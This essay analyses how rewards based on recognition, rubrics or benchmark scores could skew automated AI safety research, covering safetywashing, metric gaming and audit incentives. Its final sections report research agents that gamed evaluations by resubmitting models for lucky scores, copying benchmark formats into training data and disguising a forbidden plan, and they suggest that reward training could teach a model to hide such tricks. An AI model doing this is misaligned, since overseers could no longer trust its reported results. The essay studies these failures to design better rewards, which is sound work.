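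A reward can undo an old imbalance just as fast. If agent foundations ideas won 55% of the time and interpretability ideas 40%, the ratio would fall from 24:1 to about 1.2:1 in the same 20 steps.

The 490 depends heavily on the size of the steps. If the system multiplied its weights by exp(0.1 × win rate) instead, the ratio after 20 steps would be only 33 to 1. Developers also usually penalise a model for drifting from its starting point, which sets a ceiling. With a penalty of strength *β* on changes to the mix of subjects, the ratio would stop growing at

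24 × exp(0.15 / *β*).

The ceiling is about 490 to 1 with a *β* of 0.05 and 33 to 1 with a *β* of 0.5. Tong and colleagues set *β* to 0.03 for their judges and 0.001 for their idea models. At 0.001 the ceiling would be too high to matter. But we can't use the formula to predict what their model would do, because they rescaled the rewards within each group and went through the data only once.

The example also assumes that ideas from different subdomains compete. Tong and colleagues mostly prevented this by giving the model a paper to follow up and comparing only ideas from the same paper. The average win rate in each group is one half, so on average the model gets no more reward for following up an interpretability paper than for following up one on agent foundations. The prompt does let the model apply a paper's ideas to other tasks or introduce new problems, so a group could still contain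 ideas from several subdomains.

With this set-up, the choice of starting papers largely determines how much work each subdomain gets. Tong and colleagues used highly cited papers, which can bring back the preference for popular subjects that the matched pairs were meant to remove. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10% of interpretability papers have enough citations to qualify but only 2% of agent foundations papers do. The ratio of interpretability to agent foundations papers among the starting papers would then be about 120 to 1 before any training.

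### Safetywashing

Almost all published safety papers rely on automatic metrics, so a system trained to get its papers accepted would usually need to show a better score on some test. A developer might also reward the improvement in score directly, without using reviewers. Either reward could favour capability work if more capable models score better on the test.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named after the practice of presenting improvements in capability as progress in safety. The researchers collected 26 chatbots' results on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics problems and exam questions, and put every test on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis to give each model a capability score, the weighted sum of its test results that varied most between models. This score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the results.

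Next, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capability score and by score on each safety benchmark, with safety scores arranged so that higher always meant safer. The Spearman correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse.

| Safety benchmark | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers to questions about long texts, used in oversight research | 0.89 |
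| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of a chatbot's answers in conversation | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Answers to graduate-level science questions, used in oversight research | 0.78 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that people have used | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer that the user prefers | −0.67 |
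| WMDP, biology part | Lacking knowledge that could help with biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the benchmarks they studied track general capability closely. For comparison, the ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Even with only 26 models, a correlation of 0.8 is too large to be luck. But a benchmark unrelated to capability would often show a correlation of 0.2 in either direction by chance, so the jailbreak result is close to no relationship.

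Suppose a research system can choose between two projects. One trains an ordinary model on more data, which raises its TruthfulQA score by six points along with its other scores. The other stops a model from repeating falsehoods when it has the right information, and raises the score by three. A reward per point would be twice as large for the first project, although developers would have trained on more data anyway. Ren and colleagues describe how researchers come to favour projects like the first to please funders or the public. A system trained on the score could come to favour them without any such motive.

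The effect can come from the metric as well as the subject. A well-calibrated model is right 90% of the time when it claims to be 90% confident. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, is the sum of two parts:

Brier score = calibration error + average of *p* × (1 − *p*),

where *p* is how often the model is right at a given level of confidence. A model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time has no calibration error, and its Brier score is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. One that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is calibrated just as well, but its score is 0.24, which is worse. A reward based on the Brier score would therefore pay for accuracy. Across models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and the Brier score, but only 0.20 between accuracy and a measure that leaves out the second part.

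Careful instructions from a benchmark's makers don't always prevent misuse. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions that contain all the information needed to answer them. Its makers added these for contrast, and scores on them correlated with capability at 0.77. Ren and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind nevertheless reported those scores as a safety result.

There are two reasons to be careful with the study's conclusions. First, GPQA was designed partly for experiments in which people try to get correct answers from a system that knows more than they do, and a model's own score on it doesn't measure how well such supervision works. Second, a correlation across models doesn't show that any particular method works by adding capability. A rule that researchers compare one model's results before and after applying a method would remove much of the problem, but Ren and colleagues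 say that rules like this have been weak in practice because later researchers ignore them.

They also didn't study transparency, because it had no established benchmarks. We can therefore infer little from their results about interpretability, the largest subdomain. The clearest warning is for alignment training and scalable oversight, which together make up 27% of the tracker's safety papers.

Later research has found a less uniform pattern. *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents that operate a computer notice risks during long tasks, reports that more capable models were generally safer, though its figures leave out tasks the agent failed to carry out. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a survey of how AI agents fail, concludes that capability and safety improve together only partly, and that safety training reduced weaknesses by much more than extra capability would predict.

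Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four safety benchmarks for agents on up to 22 models. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to label records of an agent's actions as safe or unsafe. How closely its results followed general knowledge depended on the scoring. Accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records correlated at 0.71 with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but the proportion of safe records labelled correctly correlated at only 0.16. The second correlation was 0.85 when they had tested nine models and fell once they had tested 20, which is a good reason to distrust correlations from a handful of models.

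They also found a much simpler way to earn a high score. R-Judge's headline metric, F1, combines the proportion of unsafe records that a model catches with the proportion of its warnings that are right. If a fraction *π* of the records are unsafe, a model that labels everything unsafe scores

F1 = 2*π* / (1 + *π*).

In R-Judge, *π* is 0.527, so the score is 0.690. Five of the 21 models that gave usable answers scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. A research system rewarded for F1 could thus beat these five models with a detector that labels every record unsafe.

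Benchmarks that don't reward capability can have the opposite fault of rewarding incompetence. AgentHarm, another of the four, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, and its safety score doesn't distinguish an agent that refuses from one that tries and fails. WMDP likewise gives a good score to any model that knows little biology. A reward based on either could go to work that makes a model worse at everything. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that GPT-5 may be judged less safe than the much older GPT-2 because GPT-2 can't help anyone design a weapon.

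### How much harm to expect

Recognition does contain information about quality. In the NeurIPS experiment, the committees disagreed on 23% of papers, but they would have disagreed on 38% if each had accepted 26% at random. They were clearly responding to something in the papers, although their judgments could include shared prejudices.

Recognition is probably most useful for judging between papers on the same problem, because scores from different topics aren't directly comparable. A reward based on recognition therefore seems much safer for choosing between two interpretability projects than for choosing between interpretability and agent foundations.

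Safety's share of accepted papers has also risen about 25-fold since 2019, so mainstream venues evidently haven't kept safety research out. This growth is a fair reason to doubt that a system trained on recognition would abandon safety for other machine learning. It does little to address the worry about neglected problems within safety, because research on control and model organisms stayed almost absent from the proceedings throughout that period.

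The growth also came mostly from people submitting more papers, and many of them presumably cared about the risks or had funding to study them. A system trained only to earn recognition would have no other reason to work on a problem unless its developer gave it one.

The developer could do so by choosing the problem before the reward applies. A person could tell the system to work on control, collect eight ideas, and let the judge compare only those. The reward would then not affect how much work control gets, which would avoid most of the problems in the worked example.

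But the same arithmetic would apply to the kinds of idea within the problem. Suppose the problem is supervising a system that knows more than its supervisor. One idea is to raise accuracy on GPQA, and another is to work out what would show that supervision had failed. If ideas of the first kind win 55% of the time and ideas of the second kind 40%, an AI researcher that starts out proposing both equally often would propose the first kind 20 times as often after 20 steps. It would still be working on scalable oversight, but mostly on the part that a test can measure. This approach also works only if somebody already knows which problems need work.

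How much harm the reward does also depends on how much of the research AI systems do. Suppose people complete 100 projects a year on interpretability and agent foundations, four of them on agent foundations, and an AI system adds 900. If the system's ratio of interpretability to agent foundations projects were also 24 to 1, about 36 of its projects would be on agent foundations. At 490 to 1, about two would be. Agent foundations would still have six projects instead of four, so the harm would be the roughly 34 projects that never happened.

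It would be worse if the system's output also changed what people do. Funders and employers already treat publication as a signal of good work, and they might see the many well-received interpretability papers as a reason to stop paying for the four human projects.

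## Correcting the reward or replacing it

A developer who already has a reward based on recognition can run three fairly easy tests for the expected skew towards crowded subdomains and towards results that can be scored automatically. If the reward fails, the developer can correct it or replace it. Researchers have worked on three alternatives: the taste of chosen researchers, a rubric for good practice, and measured outcomes.

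### Three tests for skew

The simplest test compares the problems a system proposes before and after training, much like the missing experiment on Tong and colleagues' idea models. The builder sorts 1,000 projects from each version into subdomains and calculates each subdomain's share. Adding up the absolute differences between the two versions' shares and halving the total gives the percentage of projects that would have to change subdomain for the mixes to match. If the shares resembled the tracker's, two batches from the same model would differ by five or six points by chance. The builder should therefore also sample the starting model twice and measure the difference between the batches.

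A difference well above that level would signal a skew if the gains went to the subdomains that already get the most recognition. Detecting a change in a rare subdomain takes a larger batch. At the tracker's rate of 0.4%, a batch of 1,000 projects would include about four on control, so a fall from four to none would be weak evidence. A batch of 10,000 would include about 40, and a fall to 20 would be unlikely to happen by chance.

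The builder should sort both batches with the same classifier and prompt. Silva's classification agreed with Roytburg and Miller's on 96.6% of matched papers from FAccT, an ethics conference, but on only 37.3% of those from NeurIPS. If training made a system write more like a typical NeurIPS author, a classifier could start labeling its safety projects as general machine learning even though the problems hadn't changed.

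The mix of subdomains can also stay the same while the ideas within each one become more alike. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares the research choices of language models with those that research communities went on to make in four areas of computing. The models had less trouble finding the directions a community works on than turning them into the approaches it later pursued. So the builder should sort the projects within a subdomain by approach too, and calculate the Shannon entropy,

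*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the proportion of projects that take approach *i*. Four equally common approaches give 2 bits, and a 98% to 2% split between two approaches gives 0.14. A large fall in *H* after training means that the reward has narrowed the work, even if every subdomain has kept its share.

Another test changes an idea's topic while keeping its quality as constant as possible. For example, two abstracts could each propose training a small classifier to read a model's internal states and testing it on three open models. One classifier looks for jailbreak attempts and the other for signs that the model is hiding its aims, but the abstracts are otherwise identical. Neither should report results, because a claimed success may be more believable on one topic than on the other. People who don't know the test's purpose then compare the plans, and the test's builder drops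 any pair in which they think one is better. Tong and colleagues' controls for author and topic show that a judge can still predict citations when the topic barely varies, but they don't measure how much the topic alone changes the score.

The judge should compare each remaining pair in both orders. If it picks the jailbreak version much more than half the time, it is rewarding the topic. Even a 55 to 45 preference would multiply the ratio between the two subjects by about seven after 20 steps of the worked example, which uses invented win rates. With 200 pairs, the standard error is 3.5 points, so a 55% result could be luck. With 1,000 pairs, 55% would be about three standard errors from 50%.

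Topic swaps can't test how a judge treats conceptual work, because nobody can turn a benchmark study into a theorem about ideal agents and keep its quality constant. The builder can instead ask the judge to rank older conceptual papers whose later influence is known, such as the 2019 paper that introduced deceptive alignment. The test also needs conceptual papers that had little influence, because otherwise a judge that favoured every argument would pass.

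One design would pair each of 40 influential conceptual papers and 40 influential experimental papers with a paper of the same kind and period that led nowhere. If the judge picked the influential paper in 80% of the experimental pairs but only 50% of the conceptual ones, the gap would be about three standard errors, and the judge would be no better than chance at recognising a good argument. The builder should also pair influential conceptual papers with forgotten experimental ones, to see whether the judge marks papers down for being conceptual. Influence must be defined by something other than citations, such as whether later experiments tested the idea, because citations are the measure the test is meant to check.

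The main difficulty is that a language model may have memorised which papers became famous. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) reconstructed research directions as they would have looked at the proposal stage, but acknowledge that they couldn't control what their models had learned in earlier training. A builder could ask the judge to name each paper from a reworded abstract, then exclude the papers it identifies. That would probably remove the most influential papers first, so a pass on the remaining papers would be weaker evidence than a failure.

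### Learning the taste of chosen researchers

A developer could ask particular researchers what they think is worth doing and train on their answers. *TIGER* (Gu, Lin et al., 2026) collected 2,000 ideas in response to 400 real research requests. Two PhD researchers and three language models playing the part of researchers each rated all the ideas. The paper trained a separate reward model on each rater's scores, then trained a small idea-generating model against each reward model. The reward was the predicted taste score minus penalties for faults such as unsupported claims, poor feasibility and excessive length. Another model first rewrote each idea in plain language, so that confident wording alone would not raise its taste score.

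They tested each reward model on 80 unseen requests by checking how often it ranked two ideas in the same order as a given researcher.

| Researcher | Model trained on the same person | Model trained on the other person | Models trained on language models' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD researcher 1 | 76.6% | 74.7% | 54.4–67.1% |
| PhD researcher 2 | 80.0% | 74.6% | 45.8–62.0% |

A language model's opinion was therefore a poor substitute for either person's, although the models in the last column also saw a literature review that the others didn't. The two people had similar tastes, but other researchers may not. Fan and colleagues asked seven specialists in quantum algorithms to make 15 comparisons each, and some had opposite preferences between the same two research directions.

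The evidence that this training produces better ideas is thin, and nobody carried out the proposed studies. The two PhD researchers each made 30 comparisons between an idea from the trained model and one from GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, and preferred the trained model's idea in 19 and 17 of them. If the two models' ideas were equally good, the trained model would still win at least 36 of the 60 comparisons about 8% of the time. The general quality penalties seem to have mattered more than the taste reward. One of the language models preferred the full system's ideas in 51 of 76 comparisons with a version that had no taste reward, and in 69 of 76 with a version that had no quality judge.

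This approach would fix some faults of a reward based on recognition. A researcher can value an argument that has no benchmark, doesn't have to wait for citations, and may care about a subject that few people publish on. A developer worried about neglected problems could choose people who work on them.

But the chosen researchers often learn what is promising from the same papers and colleagues, so a panel can share a blind spot. Averaging their ratings can also erase a minority view. If four of five researchers prefer interpretability ideas and one prefers control, a majority vote will never choose control. A developer could keep the five reward models separate, as Gu and colleagues did, and use each one to guide a fifth of the projects. The researchers in that study also compared only ideas that answered the same request, so their ratings don't show which problems they prefer, and someone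 still has to choose the problems when writing the requests.

Judging alignment proposals is hard even for experienced people. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built a test from 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. Researchers discussed their disagreements before revising their scores, and the test kept only labels they were highly confident in. Even so, the estimated agreement among people was 77%. Anthropic's model Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs, about two standard errors above guessing. The proposals were all empirical, so the test doesn't measure how well people or models judge conceptual work. Keeping only confident labels may also have removed the hardest choices, where good taste would help most.

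### Scoring papers with a rubric

A rubric replaces the question of whether people will like a paper with a list of practices that it should follow. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that alignment research needs stricter standards than other machine learning because it tries to show that something harmful won't happen. The proposed code has eight principles:

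- openness about code, data and methods;
- full reporting, including failed experiments and conflicts of interest;
- claims no stronger than the evidence;
- independent verification;
- lasting care of data and models;
- red-teaming;
- an explicit account of uncertainty;
- guidance on how others should use the result.

A coder gives a paper 0 for each practice that is absent, 1 for partial and 2 for meeting a stated threshold.

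In a pilot, Navaie coded ten papers with five simpler yes-or-no markers. Four were about training on human feedback, three about red-teaming and safety evaluation, two about interpretability and one about robustness.

| Marker | Papers that had it | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case or adversarial results | 4 of 10 | 16.8–68.7% |
| Transparency and disclosure | 1 of 10 | 1.8–40.4% |
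| Independent verification | 0 of 10 | 0–27.8% |
| Explicit remaining risk or uncertainty | 9 of 10 | 59.6–98.2% |
| Complete reporting | 1 of 10 | 1.8–40.4% |

None of the ten papers in Navaie's pilot cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim. Navaie concludes that the practice can't be common. But if a quarter of all alignment papers had independent verification, a random ten would include none about 6% of the time, so the pilot only rules out high rates. Navaie was the only coder, and a larger study with two coders is under way. A new paper also usually can't cite a later replication. The result therefore shows that authors publish before anyone else has checked their work, but not how often others check it afterwards.

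A separate trial applied the full rubric to eight influential papers. Two people scored three of them and agreed on 83% of the 24 scores, with a weighted kappa of 0.79. This suggests that people can apply the rubric consistently, but it is little evidence on which to base a reward. Navaie writes that independent verification and uncertainty accounting scored near zero in every group of papers. Uncertainty accounting did average zero in all four groups, but independent verification averaged between 0.75 and 1 in three of them. A score of 1 means strong internal checks but no outside replication.

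Using the rubric as a reward would correct one clear fault of the citation judge, which scores an abstract's claims as if they were true. It would also give credit for replication packages and reports of failure, which a reward for acceptance or citations may not. But the rubric can only score finished work, so it couldn't help a system choose between ideas. It also can't measure a problem's importance, so a thoroughly documented study of a trivial question could earn full marks.

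The rubric could bring back some of the skew. All four pilot papers on red-teaming and robustness reported worst-case results, and none of the other six did, so rewarding that marker would favour two subdomains in which venues already publish many papers. A conceptual paper would get 0 for evidence if its claims are mostly qualitative. Navaie partly avoids this by setting lighter requirements for exploratory work, which needs only to label its conjectures, list its uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. A developer who just added up the eight scores would lose that protection. But if the system could choose the category for its own papers, it might call them all exploratory.

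More generally, a system can satisfy a rubric in form only. Under the detailed instructions for scoring independent verification, a package designed for outside checking gets the top mark if it comes with an invitation, support for replicators and "a clearly defined protocol", even if nobody has replicated anything. The shorter version of the rubric requires evidence that someone took up the offer, so a developer should use that wording. A language model can also easily fill a list of uncertainties with plausible entries.

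Navaie proposes seven defences, including random audits and a lottery that picks claims for independent verification. The penalty for failing has to be large if audits are rare. Suppose hollow compliance earns a reward *g*, auditors check a fraction *q* of papers, and a failed audit costs *L*. If audits always find the fault, cheating pays on average when

(1 − *q*) × *g* > *q* × *L*.

If auditors check 5% of papers, *L* has to be at least 19 times *g* to remove the expected gain from cheating. If they also miss half the faults, *L* has to be at least 39 times *g*. The lottery covers only claims in the two most serious categories, so a system could avoid it by describing a serious claim as an ordinary research finding.

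### Scoring by measured outcomes

For some alignment problems, a developer can measure whether the research worked instead of relying on opinions of it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) does this for ten failures: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking (exploiting a proxy instead of doing what the user wants) and concealing uncertainty. Anthropic's blog gives the study a broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the paper's narrower title is more accurate.

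Five copies of an AI agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure at once, for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each one on a small model for about 30 minutes, and shared the results. The score on each safety benchmark was the proportion of the gap to perfection that a method closed,

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before).

A model that rises from 60% to 90% has closed 75% of its gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined results from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if even one of them doesn't improve. They rejected methods that clearly lowered scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

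For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. Anthropic reports that the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average and spent up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven.

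The comparison with human researchers gives the agents an advantage. They tried about 150 methods per failure and could learn from each result, while the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. Even if all 150 methods were equally good, noise alone would put the best score about 2.6 standard deviations above their true level. The size of the agents' lead also depends on which figures are compared. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across runs, while the average human proposal closed 20%, but that the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

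Scoring by outcome removes the advantages of long papers, famous topics and polished abstracts. It could also support subjects that venues have hardly published, such as control. Chen and colleagues suggest that their agents could work on control protocols if given benchmarks. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had already used agents on one part of scalable oversight, the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. They report that the agents outperformed human researchers.

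Published work still influences the agents' choice of methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that built on a well-known earlier paper. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, mostly DPO. Agents that begin by reading the literature will tend to start with whatever researchers have published most. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that a language model rated as sufficiently novel, scores on the target benchmarks were at least as good. In simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

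If a system could choose which failure to work on, the reward would be skewed in a different way. A reward for the proportion of the gap closed would give almost four times as much for the most tractable of the ten failures as for the least tractable, even if the least tractable were more dangerous. The capability check also rejects only methods that make a model less capable, so a method that raised safety scores by making the model more capable would pass. A builder who wants to avoid safetywashing should record gains in capability as well as losses.

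The agents sometimes cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%), mostly because an agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Other agents copied a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating, but the agents used the score only to guide their search. Training a model with that score as its reward would have pushed it towards any trick that worked, and it might have learned to hide the trick. Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

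The larger limit is that outcome scoring works only for problems whose outcomes can be measured now. Chen and colleagues contrast their ten failures with scalable oversight in general and with getting a model to reveal what it knows, where success is much harder to check. Agents also have no benchmark to improve on when a failure is too new or too rare to have one. Someone first has to work out that the failure could happen and what would count as evidence of it, and a reward for closing a measured gap gives no credit for that work.
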